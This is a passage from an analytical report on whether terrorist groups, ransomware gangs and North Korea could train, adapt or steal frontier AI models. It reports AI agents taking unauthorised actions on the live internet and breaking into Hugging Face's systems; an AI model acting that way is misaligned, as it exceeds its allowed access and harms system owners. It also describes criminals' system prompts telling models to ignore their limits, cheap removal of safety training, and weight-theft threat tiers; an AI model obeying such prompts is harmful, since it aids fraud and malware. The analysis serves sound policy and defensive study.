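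In a pilot published in 2026, the organisation also put harmful requests to 27 leading models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. About a third of the responses gave practical help with weapons or mass-casualty attacks beyond what a web search returned. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of responses they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway.

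The models tested refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but helped with around two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user presented the same requests as research.

Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best in the pilot, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind, so the closed models were not uniformly safer than the open ones. The pilot included only four closed models, too few to settle how the two kinds compare, and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Each test was one question and one answer, with no second try after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably get more out of the same models.

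The pilot also included two open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

### Whether a taste for simple tools is reassuring

CSIS finds terrorists' history with technology somewhat reassuring. It argues that AI will make existing methods somewhat more efficient, but that many attacks will still fail because of stress, inexperience and bad logistics, which a chatbot can't fix. Small cells and lone attackers will probably become modestly more competent. CSIS still regards that as serious, and notes that the newest downloadable models are probably not far behind those of the big companies.

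Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of this account of what terrorists prefer but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a powerful open-weight model without safeguards, running on private hardware, is close to an ideal terrorist tool by the sceptics' own criteria. It is cheap, easy to use and adaptable, and it is hard to detect because there is no account to close and no company reading the conversations.

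One Islamic State supporter on the chat server recommended locally run models because companies such as OpenAI "may report you to the feds". Another said he had used one to write code and found it flawless.

Hadley's argument works best for small models, which run on an ordinary computer but are much less capable than frontier models. The strongest open-weight models are too big for that. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a rack of expensive servers. An individual would have to rent those servers or find somebody already offering the model without safeguards. Hadley acknowledges this obstacle but calls it a logistical one that disappears once anyone with the hardware offers such a service. Broekaert and Clarke point out that attackers may not need the best model, since they can accept imprecise results that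 an army would not.

Neither side expects an armed group to train a frontier model. They disagree about how much harm such a group could do with models that others publish, and each stronger open-weight release weakens the case that the harm would be limited.

### Money, chips, people and time

The Islamic State fails all four tests for training a frontier model. Even its record income in 2014 would have covered less than half of the lowest estimate of the computing cost, and it now has about $10 million in reserve. It has no legal supplier of chips and nowhere to keep a large cluster safe from attack. It has no known team with experience of large training runs, and the UN monitors report that it is still appealing for cyber experts to join.

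The other groups that live on extortion and taxes are no better able to train a frontier model. Hezbollah and the Houthis would have enough money only if Iran chose to spend billions on them, and they would still be short of chips and engineers.

It is less certain that these groups could not train a modest model with one dangerous skill. Al-Shabaab has the money, and the Islamic State had it in 2015. A group could rent the chips through a front company, but it would have to move tens of millions of dollars through banks without anyone asking where the money came from. The Turkish network that the US Treasury and Turkey broke up in January 2023 had moved hundreds of thousands of dollars. Islamic State Khorasan reportedly lost about $100,000 in cryptocurrency when police arrested the people who could open the digital wallets.

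A group that managed all this would probably have a worse model than the best ones it could download for free. So none of these groups could realistically get around withheld weights by training their own model, and the capability they can get depends on what other developers publish.

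## Cybercriminal groups: why they adapt models and do not train them

Cybercriminals seem better placed to train their own model than any other group without a state behind it, including sects and armed groups. They employ programmers, they routinely rent servers under false names, and many live in countries that won't extradite them. They are paid in cryptocurrency, which crosses borders far more easily than the Islamic State's cash and crude oil.

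### What crime pays

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Gangs now often steal the data too and threaten to publish it. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about $820 million in ransoms in 2025 (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). It expects the figure to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments, about the same as 2024's $892 million.

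Those ransoms came from many more attacks, as the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% while the share who paid fell to 28%, possibly a record low. Experts quoted in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* said companies had learned that paying rarely solves the problem, since gangs often keep the stolen data and may attack the same victim again. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports that ransomware activity has since reached new highs.

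As many as 85 groups share the money. The best figures for single groups come from *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), in which FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, added up what American financial institutions had reported.

| Group | Reported payments, 2022–2024 | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHV/BlackCat | $395.3 million | 353 |
| LockBit | $252.4 million | 353 |
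| Black Basta | $137.7 million | 171 |
| Akira | $120.9 million | 376 |

The totals include some attempted payments and leave out anything that American institutions did not report. They also overstate what each group's core team kept. In most big ransomware operations, the core team supplies the software and affiliates carry out the attacks in return for most of the ransom, commonly around 80%. On that split, ALPHV's core team would have kept about $79 million in three years. Even the full $395 million is less than a tenth of $4.1 billion, the lowest estimate of the computing cost of a model of Grok 4's size, including experiments.

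Scams bring in far more. Chainalysis found that cryptocurrency scams and fraud took at least $14 billion in 2025, up from $12 billion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*. The final figure could exceed $17 billion, and *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) uses that number. The total covers every kind of crypto scam, from fake road-toll texts to the scam centres of Southeast Asia. These centres are guarded compounds where thousands of workers, many of them trafficked, defraud strangers by message.

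At least one scam operation may have had enough money for a frontier training run. In October 2025 US prosecutors sought to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion, which they linked to Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group. They accuse him of running scam compounds, and the company denies wrongdoing. If the accusation is right, one criminal enterprise had more money than the computing for a Grok 4-sized project would have cost. But the US government already held the coins when it announced the case.

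Neither total measures theft by governments. North Korea alone took about 59% of the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency that hackers stole in 2025, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025).

### One gang's payroll

In February 2022 the Conti gang, then the highest-earning ransomware group, declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Within days, someone sympathetic to Ukraine published tens of thousands of the gang's internal chat messages, which remain one of the fullest records of how a ransomware group works.

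Chainalysis estimated that Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021. The journalist Brian Krebs, who reviewed the gang's messages, found that it had between 65 and just over 100 salaried staff at different times. An ordinary programmer earned roughly $2,000 a month. A hundred people at that rate would cost $2.4 million a year, a little over 1% of the gang's income. Much of the rest went to the leaders and to the people who broke into networks and negotiated ransoms.

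Conti had a personnel department and performance reviews, and some recruits thought they were working for a legitimate company. A gang can therefore hire under a false front, which Aum Shinrikyo never managed to do for the engineers it lacked. But it might not be able to hire people who can train a frontier model. A typical frontier AI developer costs $330,000 a year, nearly fourteen times what Conti paid a programmer. Conti could have afforded sixty of them in 2021, at about $20 million a year, but people with experience of large training runs can earn the same pay legally, at companies that also give them the chips to work with.

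Conti was also too unstable for a long project. In the week before the leak, a manager told staff that the boss had disappeared, there was no money for wages, and they should take two or three months off. By the summer the gang had stopped operating under its own name and its members had moved to other groups. Police broke into the systems of ALPHV in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. FinCEN identified 267 strains of ransomware in three years, and a strain's name often disappears when its operators fall out or want to avoid sanctions. A training project of a year or more would outlast many of these groups.

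### What criminals sell as their own AI

Criminals have been advertising AI models of their own since 2023. When researchers examined these products, they mostly found somebody else's model inside.

The first to become famous was WormGPT, which went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) traces it to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the volunteer research group EleutherAI released in 2021. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000. A security researcher who tried it that summer found its fraudulent business emails persuasive, but GPT-J was already old and much weaker than the models behind ChatGPT. WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day Krebs named its creator, and its sellers blamed the publicity.

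Imitators followed, with names such as FraudGPT, EvilGPT and DarkGPT. Some were probably fake products that criminals sold to cheat other criminals, according to Information Security Buzz, a trade news site. Unrelated sellers also put the WormGPT name on their own products.

Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, bought access to two of these later versions. The one advertised in February 2025 ran on Grok, xAI's commercial model. The one from October 2024 ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. In both cases the seller had written a system prompt, text that a model reads before each user's message, telling the model to ignore its usual limits. The system prompt of the October 2024 version mentioned Mixtral by name, and its answers included technical details that matched Mixtral's design. Simonovich thinks the seller of this version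 may also have fine-tuned it on criminal material.

The two products worked more or less as their sellers promised. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Simonovich found them largely uncensored and that they wrote fraudulent emails and password-stealing code on request. He told The Record that neither Grok nor Mixtral had a flaw in the usual sense, because the sellers were only using instructions to set the models' behaviour.

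Google's threat analysts examined Xanthorox, which appeared in early 2025, and reported in early 2026 that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, joined with open-source tools. It had looked like an exception because its seller advertised an original model on private servers, and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) repeated a report that its makers had built it specially for attacks.

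In late 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested WormGPT 4 and a free rival, KawaiiGPT. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month, or $220 for permanent access with the source code. The price of an "uncensored" chatbot has therefore fallen from about €100 a month to nothing in under three years, which would be unlikely if sellers had to recover the cost of training a model.

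| Product | Appeared | What it ran on | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | June 2023 | GPT-J, open model | €60–100 a month |
| WormGPT variant | October 2024 | Mixtral, open-weight | subscription or one-off payment |
| WormGPT variant | February 2025 | Grok, commercial | subscription |
| Xanthorox | early 2025 | Gemini and other commercial products | subscription |
| WormGPT 4 | 2025 | undisclosed | $50 a month or $220 for life |

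Some evidence suggests that cybercriminals may want to train their own models. Simonovich mentions signs that they are recruiting AI specialists to develop custom uncensored models, though they may only be looking for people who can fine-tune existing ones.

### The sum a gang would do

A gang can use a commercial model, run an open-weight model itself, fine-tune one, or train its own. The table gives the estimated cost of each option, assuming $2 per GPU-hour as in the earlier estimates.

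| Option | Approximate cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial subscription | $20–200 a month, less with a stolen login | the provider can refuse requests and close the account |
| Open-weight model on eight rented chips | $11,500 a month | limited to what others publish |
| Kimi K3 on 40 rented chips | $58,000 a month | the same, with more machines to manage |
| Fine-tuning on eight chips for two to seven days | $800–2,700 | needs suitable data and some skill |
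| Training a modest model (3e24 FLOP) | $25–59 million with experiments | worse than the best free models |
| Training a model of Grok 4's size | $4.1–9.8 billion with experiments | no criminal supply of enough chips |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 35 chips, which means five servers of eight. A criminal who resold access could spread the cost of the servers across many users. A gang could also save money by using a smaller model or turning the servers off between jobs.

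Fine-tuning can cost even less than the figures in the table. In a 2024 paper that De Gregorio cites, Volkov removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in half an hour on a single GPU.

The best downloadable models are also good at the work criminals want done. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched leading American models on two outside tests of cyber skills and cost about half as much to run. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading downloadable models four to seven months behind closed ones in these skills.

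A gang that spent $25 million on a modest model would therefore end up with something worse than it could download for free. To earn the money back by selling access at WormGPT's price of €550 a year, it would need to sell about 40,000 annual subscriptions. The Telegram channel for the Mixtral version had about 7,500 members, who can't all have been paying. Advertising to tens of thousands of strangers would also attract the kind of attention that led WormGPT to close in two months.

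Matching the frontier makes even less commercial sense. The computing would cost five to twelve times what all ransomware gangs together collected in 2025, and a gang's lead over free models would last about half a year.

Evidence on ransomware suggests that a private frontier model would not earn criminals far more than their current methods do, even if it found flaws that nobody else knows about. Gangs claimed 50% more victims in 2025 but collected no more money, so their income seems to depend more on how many victims will pay than on how many networks they can enter. Access is also cheap already. Chainalysis cites data showing that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, and it traced only about $14 million in 2025 to the brokers who sell it.

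Criminals can also buy rarer tools, such as exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about before the software's maker has a fix. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, describes in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) how the CL0P gang used one in 2021 to steal data from more than 100 organisations. The exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. About a quarter of the victims paid, and Coveware estimates that CL0P earned tens of millions. At $300,000 each, $25 million would buy about 80 such exploits. Coveware adds that such campaigns have become less effective, though CL0P tried a fifth in late 2025.

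Other gangs need hardly any technology. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns that several groups are extorting law firms by calling and emailing senior partners until one makes a mistake. Coveware expects the campaign to affect most of the hundred largest American firms. A chatbot can help by writing convincing emails, and a free one is good enough.

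Scam centres have more money, but their work is largely conversation in many languages, which cheap models already do well. Their owners would gain little from spending billions on a better model.

### Stolen computing

The sums above assume that criminals pay for their chips, but some already steal computing to mine cryptocurrency. US prosecutors charged Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, with defrauding two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million of computing in 2021 by opening accounts in the names of invented businesses and not paying. He used it to mine about $970,000 worth of cryptocurrency and later pleaded guilty.

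What Parks took was worth $3.5 million, more than half the rent for one successful run at 3e24 FLOP. But stolen machines suit mining better than training. Each machine mines independently, so when a provider closes one account, the machines on other accounts keep working. A training run needs its machines to work together on one calculation, so losing some interrupts the rest.

Training on stolen chips also has a cost, because the thief could rent them out instead. A gang that controlled 1,300 H100-class chips for 90 days could rent them out for roughly the $5.6 million it would save by using them for the training run, without hiring any AI researchers. If it broke into an AI company's cluster, copying the finished weights would be better still.

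Infected home computers are more plentiful. IPIDEA, a Chinese service that routed its customers' internet traffic through other people's devices, advertised millions of connections for rent in any week until Google disrupted it. Many devices in such networks are phones, routers and television boxes, which are useless for training. Gaming computers are better, but a typical gaming card does around 2e13 operations a second, about a fiftieth of an H800. Even if the cards worked as efficiently as chips in a data centre, the modest run would take about 64,000 of them running nonstop for 90 days, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take almost 11 million.

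### Training across the internet

Those machines would then have to train one model from different places, which engineers call decentralised training. Some AI developers are working on it openly because it could let people without a big data centre pool their chips.

The difficulty is communication between the machines. In the standard method, each machine holds a copy of the model, works on its own batch of text, and after each step sends its proposed adjustments to the others so that all the copies stay identical. For a model of 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, the adjustments come to 144 gigabytes per step. A 400-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre carries that in about three seconds. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second needs 16 hours, so uploading would take about 90 years over a run of 50,000 steps.

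Newer methods reduce the traffic by letting each machine train alone for many steps before it shares a compressed summary of what has changed. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model it finished in November 2024. Up to 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100s, trained it on a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) in 42 days. Sharing compressed updates only about every hundred steps cut the traffic roughly 400-fold.

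Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so INTELLECT-1 used around 6e22 FLOP, less than an eight-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Covenant-72B, among the largest public runs since, let anyone with suitable hardware join. It trained 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8e23 FLOP. That is about a thousandth of Grok 4's total and a sixth of the modest 3e24 FLOP run.

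Epoch AI has estimated that decentralised training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would close a thousandfold gap in about five years. It would reach 3e24 FLOP much sooner, perhaps within months. That threshold is more relevant to criminals, although by then a model of that size will be even further behind the free ones.

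The method also helps criminals less than it may seem to. Sharing updates less often makes each chip's work somewhat less useful, and the loss tends to grow as more sites join, so training takes more computation in total. Each participant still needs a machine that can hold the model. Seventy-two billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes, and training needs several times that, while a gaming card usually has between 8 and 24 gigabytes. Participants could split the model across several home computers, but those computers would have to exchange data within every training step, which brings back the communication problem.

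Distributed training might help a gang rent chips unnoticed. The gang could spread 1,300 chips over some 160 servers from dozens of providers, so that no provider saw a large customer. It would need a false identity and a working means of payment for each account, for months. The servers would also send one another large, regular bursts of traffic, an unusual pattern that investigators could follow from one machine to the next. Public projects can recruit openly, publish their code and ask participants to fix problems, but a gang would have to solve the same engineering problems with a few people it trusts, while it keeps losing machines.

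### AI in the attacks of 2026

Criminals are getting better at using AI in attacks. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the attacker was a criminal who planned to use the exploit widely. Google thinks that finding it early may have prevented the attack. By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

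Security experts called October "Black October" because so many serious flaws were disclosed that month. The two worst were in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They had gone unnoticed for years and could let an attacker take over a server. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several parties found them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranks the find among the most consequential AI has made in security. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

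The PHP developers released a fix on 21 October, and many operators took their sites offline that day. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the shutdowns were precautions and are not evidence that anyone had hacked those sites. The US cybersecurity agency CISA at first said it had seen no attacks using the flaws. Five days later it listed them as under attack and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*).

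In one of the other incidents Lake describes, a hacker used ARTEX, an AI agent made for testing defences. In some, AI agents with access to the live internet took unauthorised actions, and others were caused by human error. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit without speeding up repairs, though he thinks the imbalance may be temporary.

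Events in October made it harder to defend a prediction that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, had made a few weeks earlier. In April, Anthropic had announced its Claude Mythos model but kept it from general release, saying it was too good at hacking. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had since reached the same level, and that little had visibly changed even though its weights had been public for over a month. He wrote that even a leak of Mythos itself in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

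In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but admits to being nervous about it. He earlier used "fine" to describe how the world would have coped, but is no longer sure the word fits the expensive, forced change he expects in how the industry works with software. He thinks it does suit readers who already expected difficulty. He also gives more credit to people in the AI safety community who discussed a new era of instability reasonably, but still considers some of the warnings exaggerated, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

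Lambert also cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser and build a working attack with it. This is the clearest demonstration that a downloadable model can do such work. But Lambert argues that an attacker needs other things besides a flaw, such as a way to get victims to a malicious website.

Because of the danger, the company that made GLM-5.3 held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders a little time.

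Nobody has publicly shown, though, that open-weight models caused October's wave. Researchers found the PHP flaws with a closed model and reported them. None of the accounts above identifies the model, if any, that attackers later used on unpatched servers. This is fairly weak reassurance, because a model's developer has no logs when a criminal runs it privately. De Gregorio makes the same point about attribution.

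Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can repair a closed model after such a discovery, but it cannot recall published weights.

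### Money, chips, people and time

Ransomware gangs have at most a tenth of the money needed to train a frontier model. The biggest could afford to train a modest model, as Conti could have in 2021. A few scam operations may have had billions, but the US government already holds the best-documented fortune.

A gang with good front companies could probably rent enough chips for the modest run, or spread the run over many providers. It could not rent 75,000 to 217,000 chips unnoticed, and stolen machines would not make up the difference.

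Gangs have programmers, which the Islamic State largely lacks, but there is no public evidence that any gang has a team experienced in large training runs. Most would also struggle to finish a run, because leaks, arrests and quarrels break up even the most successful gangs, often within a few years. The run itself would give the police a large and expensive target.

A gang could plausibly train only a modest model, and it has no reason to, because it can download a better one for free. If developers stopped publishing strong models, this would change slowly. Criminals would keep using the weights already in circulation, and would put more effort into obtaining stolen accounts and bypassing the safeguards of commercial models. Spending $25 million on a private model would start to make business sense only after those weights had fallen well behind.

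## North Korea: a state funded by theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). The theft was more than seven times what all ransomware gangs collected in 2025, and about a fifth of North Korea's annual economic output. The money makes North Korea the poorest actor that could, in principle, pay for a frontier training run.

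### What the hackers take

The FBI attributes the biggest thefts to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. These include the theft of $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, in February 2025 (FBI, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Running totals come from companies that trace cryptocurrency and from governments. The main government source is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven countries set up after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of experts in 2024.

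| Period | Thefts attributed to North Korea | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | at least $1.19 billion | MSMT |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | CrowdStrike |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |
| 2017 to 30 October 2026 | $12.8 billion | TRM Labs |

The first figure is from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), the second is from a CrowdStrike report covered by Fortune (2026), and the others are from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

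The attribution of the largest thefts is fairly firm, since the FBI publicly blamed North Korea within days and Binance agreed. The attribution of smaller thefts is less certain. The MSMT's total for 2024 includes only heists that its members could attribute to North Korea with high confidence, and CrowdStrike's finding that thefts rose 51% in 2025 implies a higher 2024 figure of about $1.34 billion. The tracing companies also disagree. Chainalysis counted $6.75 billion up to the end of 2025, according to The Record, while TRM Labs' figures imply about $5.4 billion.

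The income is very uneven. Five heists account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total from TRM Labs, and without the Binance heist the 2026 total would be about $1 billion. A government funding a project this way could not know a year ahead whether it would have $1 billion or $7 billion.

### How much of it North Korea keeps

The headline totals overstate what the government can spend. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that American agencies had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion by 23 November. Most of that was in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers can block them. TRM Labs found that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in coins with no issuer to block them.

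North Korea also has to turn the coins into ordinary money. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, said that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). The size of the launderers' cut is not public. Sanctions slow the process but don't stop it. VOA, citing the MSMT, reported that North Korea had converted all of the Bybit money into ordinary currency.

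Subtracting the $2.9 billion leaves at most $4.5 billion for 2026. The table compares that sum and the 2025 total with the cost of training.

| Bill | Cost | Multiple of 2025 thefts | Multiple of 2026 thefts after freezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips for a final run the size of Grok 4's | $940 million | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The same, with experiments | $4.1–9.8 billion | 2.0–4.9 | 0.9–2.2 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 | $5 billion | 2.5 | 1.1 |
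| Buying 217,000 chips and their data centre | $11 billion | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic's compute, July to September 2026 | almost $10 billion | 5.0 | 2.2 |

The thefts of 2026 could just about pay to train a model of Grok 4's size, if North Korea could rent chips at market prices and spent all the money on them. Newer frontier models probably need at least twice as much computing, though. Everything North Korea has stolen since 2017 would cover Anthropic's current computing bill for about four months.

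According to the MSMT, the stolen money pays for nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and goods bought abroad, and North Korean officials have used stablecoins to trade in military equipment and in copper, which goes into munitions. A frontier model would have to compete for funds with the weapons that the government regards as its guarantee of survival.

### Chips and electricity

A December 2017 UN resolution bans all countries from selling North Korea machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and chips. The United States also bars almost all exports to the country except food and medicine. Manufacturers cannot openly sell North Korea a cluster, and cloud companies cannot knowingly rent it one.

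North Korea evades sanctions to import oil beyond UN limits and German limousines for its leaders. But smuggling a few hundred chips is much easier than smuggling the 75,000 to 217,000 that a training run of Grok 4's size would use. Such a run also needs matching servers, network equipment and years of spare parts. China is the obvious route, but Chinese AI companies are themselves short of advanced chips and would readily buy any that could be sent on to Pyongyang.

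The computing equipment North Korea is known to own is modest. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy reported in 2025 that researchers at the state AI institute had been using an Nvidia GeForce card, which is made for gaming.

Electricity would be less of an obstacle than North Korea's frequent blackouts suggest. South Korean government estimates put the country's output at about 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of less than three gigawatts. A cluster of 217,000 chips drawing 325 megawatts would use about 11% of that, and the slower run on 75,000 chips would use about 4%. The government gives its weapons factories priority over households and could find that much power, but it would also have to keep the supply steady for months.

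### Researchers and IT workers

North Korea has strong mathematical talent. Its team placed fourth at the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the state identifies gifted pupils early and sends many into computing. It founded an AI research institute in 2013. In 2024, Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies surveyed the country's journals and state media and found AI research on nuclear reactor safety, wargame simulation and surveillance, some of it done with scholars in China. A 2016 UN resolution required member states to suspend most scientific cooperation with North Korea, because joint research can pass on skills that sanctions are meant to deny.

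There is no reliable public count of North Korea's AI researchers. Their published work uses small models for narrow tasks, and none of it suggests experience training across thousands of chips, which a talented graduate in Pyongyang has nowhere to get.

The country's hackers are far better than its AI researchers. The MSMT describes its cyber force as approaching those of China and Russia in sophistication. But training models takes different skills from breaking into networks, and moving good hackers to AI would cost the government income.

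North Korea also has software developers work under false identities, either abroad or remotely from home. The MSMT found IT teams in at least eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China alone, and plans to send several more teams to Russia. The UN panel estimated that the scheme earns $250 million to $600 million a year. Governments have begun to act against the scheme. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*). Argentina opened an investigation into a woman accused of laundering the workers' pay (Greig, 2026, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*).

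These workers could make up for North Korea's shortage of experience, since those hired by AI companies would see how professionals run large projects. But remote contractors rarely get near a frontier training run, and the state would need dozens of people with that experience.

### What North Korea does with other people's models

North Korea already uses frontier AI as a customer. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that a North Korean hacking group had used OpenAI's models to find experts on North Korea, draft phishing messages, and get help with simple code. In January 2025, Google reported that North Korean users had turned to Gemini for similar work and for writing job applications.

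Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean IT workers were using Claude to pass technical interviews at large American companies and then to do the job. Some appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. The state previously had to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could deploy, and Claude removed that limit.

In November 2026 the FBI described a fraud in which the hackers invited victims to fake video meetings, sometimes with AI-generated likenesses of well-known people in the crypto industry. Greig reports that the scheme stole more than $400 million in 18 months. The AI needed for it is cheap and widely available.

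All of these accounts come from companies and police who could see the activity. Nobody can see it when a model runs privately, so North Korea probably uses open models more than has been publicly reported.

### What the nuclear programme proves

People who think North Korea could build anything it wanted badly enough usually point to its nuclear weapons. The country started its main plutonium reactor in 1986 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. That test yielded less than a kiloton and was probably a partial failure, but the sixth, in 2017, yielded well over a hundred kilotons. North Korea did this despite a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people and sanctions that tightened after each test. South Korea's state defence research institute estimated in 2022 that the programme had cost between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion since the 1970s, about as much as North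 Korean hackers stole from Bybit.

The programme does show that this government can keep money and scientists on a difficult project for decades. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, gave up on its failing factory after little more than a year. North Korea could also protect a data centre from the police, which no gang or sect can do.

But a nuclear bomb equivalent to those of 1945 deters an enemy today almost as well as it would have then, so it hardly mattered that North Korea built one sixty years late. A frontier model stays at the frontier for only a few months, so a project that took even five years to match Grok 4 would produce a model long out of date.

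North Korea's nuclear program also relies less on imports than an AI program would. The country mines its own uranium and based its plutonium reactor on an old British design whose details were public. The reactor is still running after forty years. North Korea got centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and then learned to build the machines itself. It cannot make advanced chips, so it would have to keep importing them as the old ones fell out of date.

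The comparison with the bomb is much closer for an actor that wants one dangerous skill, because that is also a fixed target. North Korea's patience would then help a great deal. The 1,300 chips for a modest run would cost it about $65 million, less than 4% of what it stole in 2025, and a determined smuggling effort might obtain that many. The state's biologists and weapons engineers could supply knowledge that a terrorist group lacks.

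### Stealing the weights

Theft is the obvious route to a frontier model for North Korea, which has few chips and excellent hackers. Stolen weights are a finished product, unlike a stolen bomb design, which still left a country needing plutonium. A model can run on a few dozen chips even if training it took 200,000.

The standard reference on the theft of model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It ranks five categories of attack by the resources behind them and defines a security level for each that would probably let a company defeat such attacks.

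| Category | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateur | one | days | $1,000 |
| 2 | professional looking for easy targets | one | weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | crime syndicate or insider | ten | months | $1 million |
| 4 | leading state hackers, in an ordinary operation | a hundred | a year | $10 million |
| 5 | the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | a thousand | years | $1 billion |

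The ranking describes operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. North Korea fits best in the fourth category. It has the money and staff for the fifth, since the Binance theft alone would cover that category's budget more than six times over, and South Korean intelligence put North Korea's cyber force at about 8,400 people in 2024. But it lacks the reach of the largest intelligence services, which can tap communications networks and influence suppliers around the world.

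RAND concluded that no company could yet withstand the fifth category, and that getting there would take years of work and help from governments. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for the weights of its strongest model, designed to stop criminals and most other attackers. It did not claim that these measures would stop a state programme aimed specifically at the company.

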